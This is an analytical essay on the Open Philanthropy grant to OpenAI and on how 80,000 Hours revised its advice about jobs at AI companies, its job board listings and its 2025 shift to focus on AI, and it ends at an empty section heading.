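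With *n* million dollars, the chance of at least one winner is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. A $30 million grant gives a laboratory with no other money thirty draws and a 26% chance. If the laboratory already has *m* million dollars, the grant adds a chance of 0.99ᵐ × (1 − 0.99³⁰), which is the chance that every other draw fails multiplied by the chance that at least one of the thirty succeeds. This added chance shrinks quickly as *m* grows.

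| Other money available | Chance of a winner without the grant | Chance with the grant | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 26.0% | 26.0 |
| $60 million | 45.3% | 59.5% | 14.2 |
| $200 million | 86.6% | 90.1% | 3.5 |
| $1 billion | 99.996% | 99.997% | 0.001 |

The 1% is invented, so the percentages aren't estimates for the real OpenAI, but they illustrate the two sides' disagreement over how much other money OpenAI could have used. The critic accepted that the grant would hardly matter if there was plenty. Moskovitz pointed to the "up to $1B" that OpenAI's original funders, including Elon Musk, had promised, which would put OpenAI in the bottom row.

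OpenAI probably did not have the billion dollars it had been pledged. A commenter under Hoffman's essay noted in 2017 that a pledge of a billion dollars is different from a billion dollars in the bank. Musk left the board in February 2018. According to the reports Loeber cites, he had tried to take over OpenAI and been refused, so his promises look unreliable. Another critic quoted a figure of $7.9 million for OpenAI's spending on cloud computing in 2017, a quarter of its expenses. That implies total expenses of about $32 million, so the grant's $10 million a year would have covered nearly a third. If OpenAI had kept spending at that rate for three years and nobody had replaced the grant, it would have had about sixty draws instead of ninety, as in the second row.

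But someone else might well have replaced the grant. Moskovitz objected that OpenAI did not need to impress Microsoft to survive, only to find another $30 million at whatever valuation it could get. He had sat on the board of Vicarious, an AI research company, after Good Ventures led a $15 million investment in it, and had watched it raise money several times. In his experience, raising money took an investor who got excited about the story and some modest milestones along the way.

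This is a good objection to the urn model, in which a laboratory either wins or gets nothing. It also supports part of the first critic's argument, because raising money at a lower valuation is a way of getting worse terms. People who worry about a race care about when a company succeeds as well as whether it does, and replacement money that arrived a few months late might have delayed OpenAI by a few months. The grant most likely sped OpenAI up slightly or not at all, which would make the endorsement and the board seat more important than the money.

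Two people discussing the grant disagreed about how much it could speed up the AI race before doing more harm than good, though neither had a way to measure the acceleration or OpenAI's added focus on alignment. One, who called it Open Philanthropy's best grant, suggested that making the race 0.001% faster would be well worth it if OpenAI became 5% more focused on alignment, but admitted that the real acceleration was probably much greater. The other felt that even a 0.1% acceleration would do more harm than the extra focus did good, but was open to changing their mind.

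When OpenAI promised in July 2023 to devote 20% of its computing power to alignment over the next four years, one commenter thought the grant had already proved worthwhile. Another pointed out that the promise covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured so far, while the amount used to train leading models was growing about 4.2-fold a year. At that rate, OpenAI's supply would grow about 311-fold in four years, so a fifth of its 2023 supply would be less than 0.1% of its 2027 supply.

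### Who should answer for it?

The harshest criticism came in a May 2024 post on LessWrong. Its author wrote that everyone involved in recommending the grant "shouldn't be allowed anywhere near AI Safety decision making in the future", naming Karnofsky and Christiano, and that objective outsiders should re-examine every major decision these people had taken part in. The author argued that OpenAI was putting capabilities ahead of safety, and that this was predictable because organizations seldom turn down enormous profits and power. The author also argued that people who never face consequences for terrible decisions have no reason to make better ones. The grant could have funded MIRI for about four years at its 2020 level of spending.

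Several people replied that the author had to show that the mistake was obvious in 2017, rather than just object to what OpenAI had become. One of them reasoned that if everybody had missed it, there was nobody wiser to put in charge. Hoffman had not missed it, and another LessWrong user said they had argued since 2018 against trying to influence AI companies from the inside, but a few dissenters don't show that the mistake was obvious. Even the claim that the board seat achieved little depends on hindsight. When the board fired Altman, traders on prediction markets thought there was a reasonable chance he would stay out, and if he had, the grant might now look like a triumph.

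Others worried that if the community drove out people whose bold grants failed, those who remained would learn to make small, safe ones, because people notice a large grant that goes wrong but not a good grant that was never made. One commenter therefore proposed judging leaders by how they had treated people who disagreed with them. On the public evidence, Karnofsky does fairly well by that standard, since he published his reasons, disclosed his conflicts of interest and called the matter debatable.

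One critic of the post thought it was an attempt to find scapegoats, and recommended the kind of blameless review that Google's engineers hold after a failure. In these reviews, which originated in medicine and aviation, reviewers assume that everybody meant well and acted sensibly on what they knew, then look for what went wrong in the system. People who expect to lose their careers will probably not say what happened, and the community would then learn less about why the grant went wrong, if it did.

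A critic answered that blameless reviews work when managers investigate their own staff, because the managers can insist on answers. The critic doubted that anyone could do the same with Karnofsky, whose organization funded so much of the field. The advocate of blameless reviews conceded that this made a difference, and would have been more sympathetic to a demand for an investigation or an apology. That was a sensible position, but no investigation or apology followed. Someone still has to start a blameless review, and Open Philanthropy answered only to its donors, one of whom had already defended the grant.

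Wei Dai had made a different complaint the previous December. In *Sam Altman / Open AI Discussion Thread* (Salter, 2023), he wrote that effective altruists had given Altman money and credibility in exchange for a board seat, without good reason to trust him. He said they then mostly avoided criticizing Altman or OpenAI until the board fired Altman without warning. Toner had even apologized for mild criticism in an academic paper. If Dai is right, the partnership took away some of the freedom of Open Philanthropy's allies to speak, which the urn analogy leaves out.

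Some people thought the grant had been reasonable and the mistake was losing the influence it bought. One LessWrong commenter still considered $30 million a fair price for a board seat at what became the leading AI company, under a structure that gave a nonprofit control, but was baffled by how little anyone had done to keep that influence. About half the board seemed to care about AI safety at the start of 2023, and a year later none of its members did.

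The original terms may be part of the answer. If the agreement lasted only three years, as Loeber's reader maintained, Open Philanthropy had no right to a seat after early 2020, and Karnofsky and Toner served after that only because the other directors accepted them. When it made the grant, Open Philanthropy was planning for AI that might transform the world within twenty years, so it needed influence that would last until OpenAI had to make decisions about dangerous AI. The influence it paid for seems to have ended before GPT-3 came out.

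## How did 80,000 Hours change its advice on jobs at AI companies?

Some people blamed the OpenAI grant for drawing idealists to the company. 80,000 Hours was a more direct target for that criticism because it tells readers where to work and links to vacancies. In June 2023 it published a review of careers at leading AI companies and summed up its recommendation as "it's complicated". It decided to revise the review in May 2024 and posted the new version to the EA Forum on 30 August. The overall recommendation was the same, but the detailed advice was much more cautious. By then 80,000 Hours had also limited the OpenAI listings on its job board to security and safety work, about a year after a critic first complained.

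### Two versions of the same verdict

In 2023, 80,000 Hours treated jobs at AI companies mainly as an opportunity with some dangers. A year later, it presumed that the jobs were dangerous and looked for exceptions.

| | June 2023 | August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Typical job | Many jobs could reduce the risk | The overwhelming majority probably speed up dangerous AI |
| Capabilities work | Probably harmful overall, but many jobs, especially junior ones, do no harm | Avoid work that mainly speeds up transformative AI, with exceptions |
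| Jobs to avoid | Making large training runs more efficient; marketing, commercialization and fundraising | Any work on more powerful models; also product, design, communications, HR, sales and operations |
| Companies | OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all "seem reasonably inclined towards safety" | Specific concerns about OpenAI and Meta |
| Influence from inside | One of three main advantages | A bonus, and probably not a big reason to join |
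| Leaving | One tip among several | Part of the recommendation itself |

80,000 Hours changed its advice most on capabilities work. In 2023 it already thought that faster progress was probably harmful, because society would have less time to prepare. But it guessed that it was right, in some cases, to recommend jobs that might do this harm, and said it could easily change its mind. It reasoned that a junior employee has little effect either way, so the skills and contacts would matter more than the work. In 2024 it still rated those skills and contacts among the best available, but it called the argument about lost time "very powerful" and turned it into a rule of thumb.

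80,000 Hours stopped short of an absolute rule partly because of the hardware overhang argument. The world's computing power keeps growing whether or not AI researchers make progress. If they stopped for five years and then resumed, they could use all the extra power at once, and AI might improve so fast that nobody had time to study systems that were nearly dangerous. Slowing down now could therefore make the later stages riskier. 80,000 Hours gave this argument in both versions of its advice, so it helps explain the exceptions but not the change.

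Both versions also let readers take a job on the danger list if they "feel awesome" about the company as a force for good. This is a big exception, because people tend to apply to companies they already admire. 80,000 Hours itself warned in 2024 that employees would give applicants a biased picture, since companies hire people who believe in what they are doing.

In 2023, a forum reader asked how to choose between the companies and urged 80,000 Hours to be more opinionated. A staff member replied that they had no confident view. The 2024 version was more opinionated, at least about OpenAI. 80,000 Hours noted that Altman, during the fight over his dismissal, had seemed willing to take the staff to Microsoft, where the nonprofit's mission would not have bound them. It also noted that OpenAI's superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI smarter than people, had reportedly never received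 the computing power OpenAI promised it in 2023. OpenAI dissolved the team after several senior members resigned over a lack of support.

Even so, 80,000 Hours did not tell anyone to avoid OpenAI. It referred readers to AI Lab Watch, a website that scores companies on safety, which at the time ranked OpenAI second, behind Anthropic and ahead of Google DeepMind. 80,000 Hours was more critical of Meta, which had expressed no concern about catastrophic risks and whose chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, was a prominent sceptic of them.

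80,000 Hours changed the prominence of its advice about leaving more than the content. In 2023 it told readers to keep themselves free to switch jobs, and suggested saving enough to live on for six to twelve months. In 2024 it moved the point into the summary, where it told readers to be willing to leave if they came to think the work was harmful. It also moved the risk of contributing to dangerous AI from second place, behind the difficulty of getting hired, to the top of its list of disadvantages.

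Both versions of 80,000 Hours' advice suggested that a concerned employee could become part of a company's "conscience" by complaining, whistleblowing or resigning. Two people who commented on the revised version thought it underestimated how hard it is to act on one's conscience at work. At 23, one had reported a bullying manager at News Corporation for falsifying figures, and quit as soon as the investigation ended. The other had represented about a hundred colleagues in a pay dispute, was then called to intimidating meetings over trivial remarks, and kept quiet in later disputes. These are only two stories, and neither is about AI, but both people won their original fight and still found the personal consequences serious.

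### What the experts were asked

80,000 Hours based the review partly on surveys of people it considered experts. For the first survey, it chose the 22 people it thought best informed about jobs that advance AI capabilities, knowing that their views differed. It asked them whether someone who wants to prevent an AI catastrophe should be open to such jobs. Eleven replied, and 80,000 Hours published their answers. It had run one follow-up survey by June 2023 and a second by August 2024, but the review gives no numbers for either.

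The surveys were more useful as a source of arguments than as a measure of how common each opinion was, because the panel was picked for its range of opinion and half of it did not answer. One respondent pointed out that about 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, in 2021, so one more person doing capabilities work would add only 1/6,000 to the total. The respondent thought that safety would gain much more if that person learned from the work and later helped shape an organization's decisions.

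80,000 Hours quoted this in a footnote and said it was wary of such reasoning because people can use it to justify unethical actions. The reasoning is also a problem particularly for a careers adviser, because the respondent excluded "big actors", such as important companies and funders, and an organization with thousands of readers is more like a big actor than like one applicant. If 600 people followed the advice, they would add a tenth to the total.

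### Did it admit that it had changed?

One EA Forum user asked the AI model Claude to compare the two versions. The user concluded that the tone had shifted significantly and that 80,000 Hours didn't seem to have acknowledged the change.

80,000 Hours explained the change more openly in its forum post than elsewhere. In the post's second and third sentences, it said it had decided on the update because events had made it more concerned about jobs at AI companies. On its website, it wrote only that it had substantially updated the article "to reflect more recent developments and thinking". It used almost the same phrase in its general announcement, *Updates to our research about AI risk and careers* (2024), where the article was the fourth of five items. There it summarized the arguments for and against such jobs but didn't mention that it had become more concerned about them.

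In the same announcement, 80,000 Hours stated another change plainly. The first item was that AI governance had overtaken technical safety research at the top of its career rankings, and it gave nine reasons, including that governance jobs inside AI companies can be critical. So the charge is fair to the website but not to the forum post. Forum regulars would probably have heard about OpenAI's troubles anyway, but someone who read the review in 2023 and took a job because of it was more likely to go back to the website, if they went back at all.

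The page has changed again since then, with less explanation. In September 2026 it still gave August 2024 as the date of its last substantial update and named the leading companies "as of summer 2024". But 80,000 Hours had added a paragraph on OpenAI's legal struggle to end its nonprofit's direct control and a link to Carlsmith's (2025) essay *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, so it must have edited the page after early November 2025.

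The omissions matter more than these minor additions. 80,000 Hours still cited Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy as a good example, without mentioning that seven months earlier Anthropic had withdrawn its promise to pause. The company rankings were also two years old. The article had become outdated, as 80,000 Hours warned in 2024 that it soon might.

### From IT support to safety work

The job board was harder to defend than the review, because a listing has little room for caveats. In May 2023 a critic emailed 80,000 Hours staff about the jobs at OpenAI and Anthropic that the board listed under AI safety. These included an IT engineer to support OpenAI's Mac computers and audiovisual equipment, and a product manager to prototype new services at Anthropic. Staff removed one listing, for a software engineer, because it looked more focused on capabilities than the advertisement they had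 originally seen.

Similar jobs were still on the board in February 2024, when the critic complained publicly. Benjamin Hilton, who had written the 2023 review, replied that a job at one of these companies could be the best step for some readers even if it had nothing to do with safety. He said this was the core reason for listing such jobs.

So 80,000 Hours was listing these jobs on purpose, but many of its users had not realized. In 2023 another critic ran a Twitter poll, telling respondents that the board mixed high-impact jobs with jobs meant to build skills, and that nobody could tell which were which. Of the 140 votes, 55% were for the answer that the voter had not known this and thought it important. Respondents were self-selected and the wording encouraged alarm, so the figure is probably too high for users in general. 80,000 Hours rewrote its explanations, and that September the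 critic said the complaint was mostly resolved, but added in August 2026 that the board looked misleading again. Conor Barnes, who manages the board, has told the same critic that he doesn't consider the distinction hidden, because the skill-building jobs have a "Career development" tag.

Barnes removed some of the OpenAI listings in mid-2024, after reports about how the company had treated its safety team and departing staff. He kept the jobs that worked directly on safety and those in information security, which protect AI models from theft, but dropped jobs with a looser connection to safety. Most people learned of this in July, when he mentioned it in reply to someone who wanted him to go further.

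### The case for removing OpenAI

Raymond Arnold, who works on the LessWrong site, argued that 80,000 Hours should remove OpenAI from its job board entirely. Two waves of alignment researchers had left the company, and several people in the second wave said they had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly as it approached AGI. The first wave had said little, but Arnold discounted their silence because of OpenAI's non-disparagement agreements. He also thought the company's broken promises made it hard to trust any new ones. He wrote that OpenAI no longer deserved the benefit of the doubt and should have to show that good people could achieve something there.

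Arnold accepted that a few people might do good at OpenAI. They would need a clear plan, good contacts and the strength to keep their own judgement under social pressure, and he thought a job advertisement was a poor way to find them. He thought keeping the security jobs was reasonable, though he weakly disagreed with it, and he was less sure about removing Anthropic. An apology from OpenAI would have done little to regain his trust, and the most convincing step he could think of was for Altman to leave for good.

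Barnes agreed that OpenAI had been manipulative, and he had lost confidence that it would prioritize preventing a catastrophe. But he did not consider a listing on the job board an endorsement of the organization, and he thought a person could do good work in a job even if the employer's mission was bad. He assessed the safety jobs team by team. He was glad to see people join the teams working on alignment and on tracking catastrophic risks, but had more doubts about a third team, whose safety work might blend into product work. He didn't expect the teams' descriptions of themselves to be straightforward lies, and said he would reconsider if their published research didn't match.

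Arnold thought this was too trusting, since a company can mislead people without lying. OpenAI used the word "alignment" for work that also made its products more useful, so a job that mainly advanced capabilities might still be truthfully described as alignment work. Barnes's test was also slow, because by the time a team has published enough research to be judged on, it has already hired people through the job board.

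The exchange did change the wording of the listings. Barnes had added a note saying that OpenAI was the subject of news stories about its safety work. One commenter found the note misleading and far too positive, and Barnes admitted that he had written it while events were unfolding and neglected to update it. He revised the notes twice that summer. Arnold called the first revision insufficient and the second an improvement.

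### What a listing implies

80,000 Hours now says in its answers to common questions that "we endorse the role, not the organisation". This distinction makes sense, and people often apply it to governments. Somebody can recommend a job in a health ministry without approving of the country's foreign policy.

Judging a job separately from the company works less well for safety teams, which need their employer's cooperation. The superalignment researchers' jobs looked excellent, but OpenAI reportedly never gave them the computing power they needed. To judge whether such a job is worth taking, 80,000 Hours would have to judge the company's leaders too.

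Users could reasonably assume that it had done so, because the line at the top of the board described the jobs as "Handpicked to help you tackle the world's most pressing problems with your ...". 80,000 Hours tells users to treat a listing as a positive signal, but its staff normally spend less than a minute on the details when they already know the organization and the type of job. In that time they can screen out a sales job but can't find out whether managers will let a safety researcher do the advertised work.

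Staff sometimes make exceptions to the policy of judging only the job, and act on their opinion of the whole organization. Barnes has written that he took down the listings of Manifund, a charity that runs a funding platform, after reading some news about it, and did not announce the removal. Arnold had asked him to do the same with OpenAI.

One commenter in the 2024 discussion thought 80,000 Hours should separate jobs at organizations it endorsed from the others on its job board. The commenter said the existing approach was probably fine, though, if a survey found that fewer than about 10% of the board's users took a listing as an endorsement of the organization. 80,000 Hours could run that survey cheaply, but it doesn't appear to have published one.

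### Who would take the jobs otherwise?

Defenders of the listings argued that OpenAI would fill its safety jobs whatever 80,000 Hours did, so it was better to fill them with people who cared about safety. Arnold answered that a company usually hires the candidate it expects to do the work best, so whoever gets the job is probably a little better at it than the next candidate. He also thought OpenAI was good at steering able people into harmful capabilities work. In its revised review, 80,000 Hours similarly rejected the excuse that somebody else would do a harmful job anyway.

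The same reasoning favors taking a job that actually reduces the risk, because a slightly better employee would be a gain. The two sides therefore couldn't settle the argument by asking whether someone else would take the job. They still had to decide whether OpenAI's safety jobs did any good, and both were judging from outside the company.

Another critic objected to listing OpenAI's jobs even if the jobs are useful. The critic argued that OpenAI is the most famous AI company in the world, so anyone who could make an important contribution to its safety research has heard of it and probably knows people who have worked there. A listing mostly changes the plans of newcomers, who have fewer contacts and are the least prepared to resist pressure from an employer. The critic allowed that security jobs may be different, because a good security specialist might never have thought of applying to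 OpenAI.

I find this more persuasive than the argument about endorsement. A commenter who generally defended the job board conceded that listing OpenAI's safety jobs did little good, though he thought it also did little harm. If the critic is right, Barnes should have kept the security jobs and dropped the safety ones.

The problem grew when 80,000 Hours began to reach people who knew much less about AI safety. In 2025 it started a YouTube channel, and the first video, about a scenario that could end in human extinction, soon had 800,000 views. An academic followed the links from the video to the job board and found that three of the top five jobs were at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The review of whether to take such jobs was much less prominent. The academic suggested putting them in a separate category, or making users answer a few questions first, as investors sometimes have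 to before buying a risky asset.

The academic also said that 80,000 Hours had helped to weaken university research on AI safety and governance, a harm mostly overlooked in the debate about OpenAI. By approving of safety jobs at the companies, it had given idealistic researchers permission to take the better-paid option. Universities might otherwise have supplied more independent critics and government advisers. The academic had once written a report with OpenAI staff and had come to trust the company more because of it. At the time, OpenAI's leaders were writing the contracts that would let them punish departing critics.

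In the same discussion, Barnes stated the current policy more firmly than anyone had in 2024. He wrote that the board does not list capabilities jobs at frontier companies and aims to list only safety jobs that can make a real difference. It also won't list a job that he thinks does more harm than good, even if a conscientious person might do less harm in it than someone else. He said the board might list a job that the average recruit would do harmfully if its users would do better because of their background in effective altruism. He couldn't think of an example, and most people who arrive from a popular video don't have that background.

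### Advising the people already inside

By 2026, the organization was also appealing to people who already worked at the companies. On a page accompanying its video about OpenAI, 80,000 Hours invites current and future staff of frontier companies to ask for advice and tells them that their influence "may disappear soon". One of its examples is a group of OpenAI employees who raised concerns about the company's political activities and got clarifications and commitments. In 2024, 80,000 Hours had thought that speaking up would probably make no difference in many cases. The page doesn't tell staff to resign, and its examples include both people who stayed and people who left.

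The page's reading list includes an article on whether Altman can be trusted. In November 2026, 80,000 Hours then urged political pressure. In *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, published in its newsletter, Wiblin (2026) argued that the public could probably have a larger effect than the AI companies. He thought the US government could easily stop a race to superintelligence if that were its top priority.

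Some critics think 80,000 Hours and its allies are still far too friendly to the industry. *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, a post on the EA Forum, answers "always 'No'" to whether they should work at a frontier company, because none is on track to solve the hard problems of alignment. Williams (2026) makes a similar complaint about the whole movement in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*. Removing OpenAI from 80,000 Hours' job board would not have hidden its jobs from effective altruists. In mid-2026 the separate *Effective Altruism Opportunities Board* advertised a $325,000 job assessing catastrophic risks at OpenAI and labelled it as having direct high impact.

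### A narrowing, with one reversal

80,000 Hours has narrowed its advice on safety and security jobs but has not reversed it. It recommended some of these jobs in 2023 and still does, with more warnings and less confidence in OpenAI. It did not do what Arnold asked, and its advice is even further from what people who oppose all work at frontier companies want.

80,000 Hours has reversed its advice on jobs at these companies that are unrelated to safety. In February 2024, Hilton defended listing such jobs on the grounds that they were good for readers' careers. Within about eighteen months, Barnes was telling critics that the job board aimed to list jobs that could contribute to safety, and 80,000 Hours was advising readers in its review to avoid most others. It never announced this as a change of mind, so readers have to piece it together from the revised review and Barnes's replies to critics.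 People who had taken commercial jobs at AI companies on the earlier advice and still worked there had the most reason to know about the change.

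## How did supporters respond when 80,000 Hours narrowed its focus to AI?

In March 2025, 80,000 Hours announced that it would narrow its focus to AI. This was a larger change than its retreat from commercial jobs at AI companies, which readers had been left to piece together. Until then it had offered free articles, podcasts, job listings and one-to-one advice to people interested in several global problems, though it had ranked AI as the most pressing since 2016. Shortly before the change, it told donors that it concentrated on threats to the long-term future, such as AI and pandemics, but readers could also find guides to factory farming, global health and climate change. About a third of its podcast episodes in 2024 were about AI. Jobs in AI safety and policy drew roughly 240,000 clicks that year, a quarter of the job board's total.

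Niel Bowerman, the chief executive, announced the new strategy on the EA Forum in *80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025). He wrote that the organization would put its "proactive effort" into helping people make the arrival of AGI go well. It would keep existing articles up but mostly stop publishing new ones on unrelated subjects. Bowerman thought AGI was plausible by 2030, much sooner than most of his colleagues would have guessed five years earlier. He also thought that the risks were serious, that few people were working on them, and that governments had not yet settled the laws governing the technology. In his view, 80,000 Hours was too small to cover AI well and keep writing about everything else.

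Bowerman wrote that some readers would disagree because they expected AGI later than 80,000 Hours did, or thought it less dangerous. Others would prefer the old strategy of covering many problems, whatever they thought about AI. He acknowledged that the decision would leave other causes more neglected and called it a bet that might fail. He pointed readers to other careers services, Probably Good and Animal Advocacy Careers.

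Two weeks later he said that roughly 80% of podcast episodes would be about AI, up from roughly 40% over the previous two years. The advisers would speak to much the same people as before, because they already favored applicants interested in AI. Staff would spend less time finding jobs in global health, animal welfare and climate change for the job board.

### Approval and regret

By mid-April the announcement had 228 points, but the most popular comments under it expressed regret.

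| Comment | Points |
|---|---|
| The new direction is valuable, even exciting, but losing the old 80,000 Hours is deeply sad | 185 |
| Central organizations should not commit themselves to a single cause | 158 |
| The Centre for Effective Altruism will go on supporting every cause, and respects the decision | 131 |
| University groups will probably stop sending newcomers to 80,000 Hours for advice | 68 |
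| The announcement is insensitive to people who work on other problems | 53 |
| Large organizations seemed too slow to react to AI, so this is very welcome | 51 |
| This is cause neutrality working as it should | 33 |

These scores probably understate the support. Readers who simply agreed could vote for the announcement, while those with reservations needed a critical comment to vote for. The most popular comment also praised the new direction, so not all of its 185 points came from opponents.

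The second commenter objected to the narrower focus even though he worked on AI full-time and shared 80,000 Hours' best guess that it was the most pressing problem. He was unsure of that guess and thought that a central organization sets the tone for everyone else. He was also puzzled by the timing, since 80,000 Hours had recently given factory farming and war between great powers more prominence.

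One supportive commenter argued that staff had wanted to concentrate on AI for some time, and that an organization works badly when its stated mission differs from what its employees care about. If 80,000 Hours had kept its old mission, he thought, it might have lost its senior people and their experience.

A smaller group thought the change did not go far enough. One critic called it "catastrophically naive" to talk about helping the transition to AGI go well, because he saw no safe way to make the transition. He wanted 80,000 Hours to campaign for a shutdown. Arden Koehler, who runs the website, replied that she was much less pessimistic than he was about AGI and more pessimistic about getting the whole world to stop. She added that working out how a pause could succeed would fall within the new strategy.

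### The way in

The most common worry was that the change would put off newcomers. In the 2024 EA Survey, 59% of respondents said 80,000 Hours was important in getting them involved in effective altruism, more than named anything else. One commenter had found the movement while looking for a career that did good, and was sure he would have skipped a website about AI. He later came to see threats to human survival as a top priority, gave the largest share of his donations to AI work, and managed the French translation of 80,000 Hours' career guide. If many people follow that path, a narrower website could eventually bring fewer people into AI safety too.

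An organizer at the University of Chicago said his group asked everyone who finished its introductory course to apply for advice from 80,000 Hours, but would now probably have to send them elsewhere. He said the organizers had already felt uneasy about these referrals the previous term, because they presented the service as open to every cause while knowing that it leaned towards AI. Another commenter said that sending people there now would feel like a bait and switch. Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, replied that it was far better for 80,000 Hours to be honest about where its advice led than to give "the mere appearance of openness".

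Nanda's point is strong if 80,000 Hours had already decided what careers its readers should pursue. A third commenter pointed out that advisers can also choose how far to steer people. A therapist may have firm opinions about what a client should do and withhold them without deceiving anyone. 80,000 Hours had never been that neutral, and he saw the announcement as a further move from advising towards recruiting.

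Staff mostly acknowledged the loss. Chana Messinger, who had recently joined to run the video team, called it "definitely a hit" but thought the change was worth it overall. Koehler accepted that the audience might shrink, but she hoped to reach new people, such as older professionals who respond to urgency. She also argued that careers differ so much in their effects that a smaller audience could still do more good.

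The dispute continued in May, when the forum essay *The soul of EA is in trouble* described 80,000 Hours as effectively announcing that the analysis was done. On this view, comparing causes was the core of effective altruism, and its best-known careers adviser had stopped doing it. Koehler replied that every organization has to choose some intermediate goal on the way to doing good. That is true, but 80,000 Hours also helps other people choose their goals, which most organizations don't do.

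### A bet on short timelines

One commenter admired Bowerman for doing something awkward because he thought it right, but objected to one piece of his evidence, a forecast of AGI on the prediction website Metaculus. An AI could meet the criteria for AGI in that forecast by passing tests of coding and general knowledge and assembling a complicated model car, among other things. None of this requires working on a task for weeks or learning a new job as fast as a person does. Bowerman agreed that the criteria were a mediocre proxy. He had included the forecast to show how far predictions had moved, and had cut a footnote explaining its defects to keep the post short.

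Cody Fenwick, another staff member, noted that the Metaculus forecast had moved from around 2056–2058 in March 2022 to 2030 three years later. When a sceptic cited a 2022 forecasting tournament as a reason to doubt that AI would transform the world soon, Fenwick replied that even the tournament's experts expected advanced AI by 2046, and its "superforecasters", people with excellent records of prediction, by 2060.

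Others asked what would happen to 80,000 Hours' reputation if AI progress stalled. Koehler said its reputation might suffer, which would reduce its influence, but that a stall would be good for the world. Another reader noted that people rarely mentioned the opposite case, in which an organization gains credit for recognizing an enormous problem early. AI progress since then has supported the decision to focus on AI, and by 2026 Barnes, who manages the job board, thought a plateau very unlikely.

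80,000 Hours has been vaguer about what would change its mind. Bowerman wrote that it planned to identify signs that the strategy was going wrong. One commenter asked when it would do so and whether it would publish them. Another suggested that it promise, for example, to return to a broader focus if investment in AI fell below a set amount or models failed a chosen test by 2030. Neither had received an answer in the thread by mid-April, and 80,000 Hours does not appear to have published a list of signs since. *Our strategy at 80,000 Hours* (2026) says that the organization's activities would change if it no longer considered AI the most pressing problem, but does not say what evidence would persuade it.

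### Who should have started again?

Many critics would have accepted the same AI programme under another name. The most popular comment asked 80,000 Hours to keep a lean version of its old service and launch the new one separately, because smaller groups could not quickly replace the trust and search rankings it had built over thirteen years.

Another commenter argued that some organization should give career advice across causes, and that 80,000 Hours should do it because it is the best candidate. Someone replied that there should be an excellent careers service for AI risk, that it has to exist now, and that only 80,000 Hours could provide one quickly. If both arguments are sound, the choice depends on which service matters more over the next few years and which is easier for others to provide. The critics had good evidence that the old service was valuable, but that evidence alone could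 not answer either question.

Staff had considered a second website. Koehler suggested the name "10,000 Hours?", which is about five years of full-time work, compared with roughly a whole career for 80,000 hours. She leaned against a second site because it would take time to build and the main site would still fail to convey how urgent the staff thought AI was. Fenwick said there was no separate part of the organization to spin off. 80,000 Hours kept its name and its general slogan about high-impact careers. One reader thought this could do harm because people might assume the organization still covered global health careers and not fill the gap.

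### The audience afterwards

80,000 Hours (2025) published a review that September, and 80,000 Hours' *Half-year update* covers the rest of the year.

| Measure | 2024 | After the announcement |
|---|---|---|
| Podcast listening and viewing | 375,000 hours | 560,000 hours a year, as of June 2025 |
| Advising calls | 1,317 | About 1,400 expected in 2025 |
| Website visits | 6.6 million | Fewer in 2025 |
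| Clicks on job listings | 961,519 | Below target in the last quarter of 2025 |

None of these figures isolates the effect of the change. The podcast had begun publishing video in late 2024, which accounts for much of its growth. 80,000 Hours blamed the fall in website visits mainly on cuts to its marketing, and said it missed the job board target because the team was busy with another product. The new video channel also drew a large audience, with 5.1 million views of its first long film by September. Readers interested in other causes could have been leaving steadily while newcomers replaced them.

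Employers noticed little difference. Their median satisfaction with the job board was 8 out of 10, the same as in 2024, although more weak candidates were applying. 80,000 Hours surveyed 91 organizations and learned of about 181 placements it had not known about, but did not say how many came after the announcement.

Donors had little chance to object by withholding money. Before the change, Open Philanthropy had already supplied 80% of what 80,000 Hours was trying to raise for its general budget, and 80,000 Hours was not raising money in September 2025.

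### The job board in 2026

In July 2026 the 80,000 Hours job board stopped listing mid-career and senior jobs in global health, animal welfare and climate change, but kept jobs in biosecurity, nuclear security and building effective altruism. Barnes explained in *Why we’re increasing the AI focus of our job board* that that year's models had improved faster than he expected, and that he now thought it quite plausible that transformative AI would arrive within five years. He doubted that it would go well by default, so he wanted experienced people to work on it.

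Junior jobs in the excluded fields did too, because Barnes hoped that people would learn useful habits in them, such as careful estimation, and later take those habits to work on AI. He said so openly and acknowledged that the charities advertised the jobs for a different purpose.

Barnes also answered objections in advance. He argued that AI's urgency outweighed any advantage other causes had in tractability. To the objection that some people are better suited to other causes, he replied that suitability usually depends on the type of job, since every field needs managers and communicators. This is convincing for an operations manager but less so for someone who has studied malaria for twenty years, and such expertise matters most in the senior jobs he removed.

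He did not expect to lose many users. Since the 2025 change, about 88% of users had clicked only or mostly on jobs relevant to transformative AI, 8% only or mostly on other jobs, and 4% on a balance of the two. But by then the board had been promoting AI jobs more heavily for a year, so the figures may leave out people with other interests who had already left.

### What did the notice achieve?

80,000 Hours announced its 2025 decision after making it but before most of its effects had occurred. In *80000 hours pivots to AI and how EA should handle community*, a newcomer to the forum complained about the lack of warning or consultation. One reply said that the movement's leading institutions had favored AI for years and that "blatant" honesty about it helped young people decide for themselves. The newcomer then thought slightly better of how 80,000 Hours had handled the announcement, but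 still thought earlier notice would have given other groups time to prepare.

Later events support the newcomer's view. Zachary Robinson, who runs the Centre for Effective Altruism, thanked 80,000 Hours for making it clear which work it was giving up, but said his organization could not take on careers advice for the time being. The Centre's own job board began listing full-time jobs across causes only in April 2026, thirteen months after 80,000 Hours' announcement (Hasselblad, 2026, *The EA Opportunities Board now has full-time roles*). Almost half the board's visitors were not using the other popular boards. Probably Good was growing quickly by then, but it had received the grant that paid for its expansion in late 2024, before the announcement.

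Bowerman acknowledged some drawbacks of the decision in 2025, but this earned less goodwill than it might have because he left out the ones readers cared about most. He mentioned neglected causes, but not the loss of newcomers or how the decision would feel to people working on other problems. The commenter who called the post insensitive suggested adding a sentence to admit that the decision could hurt people and might be wrong. Bowerman apologized and said he was grateful for work on global health and factory farming. The commenter still disagreed with the decision, but wrote that hearing this made "a big difference". Koehler added that she had edited the announcement for clarity and brevity, and wished she had done more to show that the staff understood the drawbacks.

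Barnes handled the 2026 change differently. Before announcing it, he consulted the people who ran three other job boards, and he linked to those boards more prominently on his own board. He also apologized to the organizations whose jobs he would no longer list, and wrote that he hoped he was wrong about the danger.

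## What happens when a research team drops its method after testing it?

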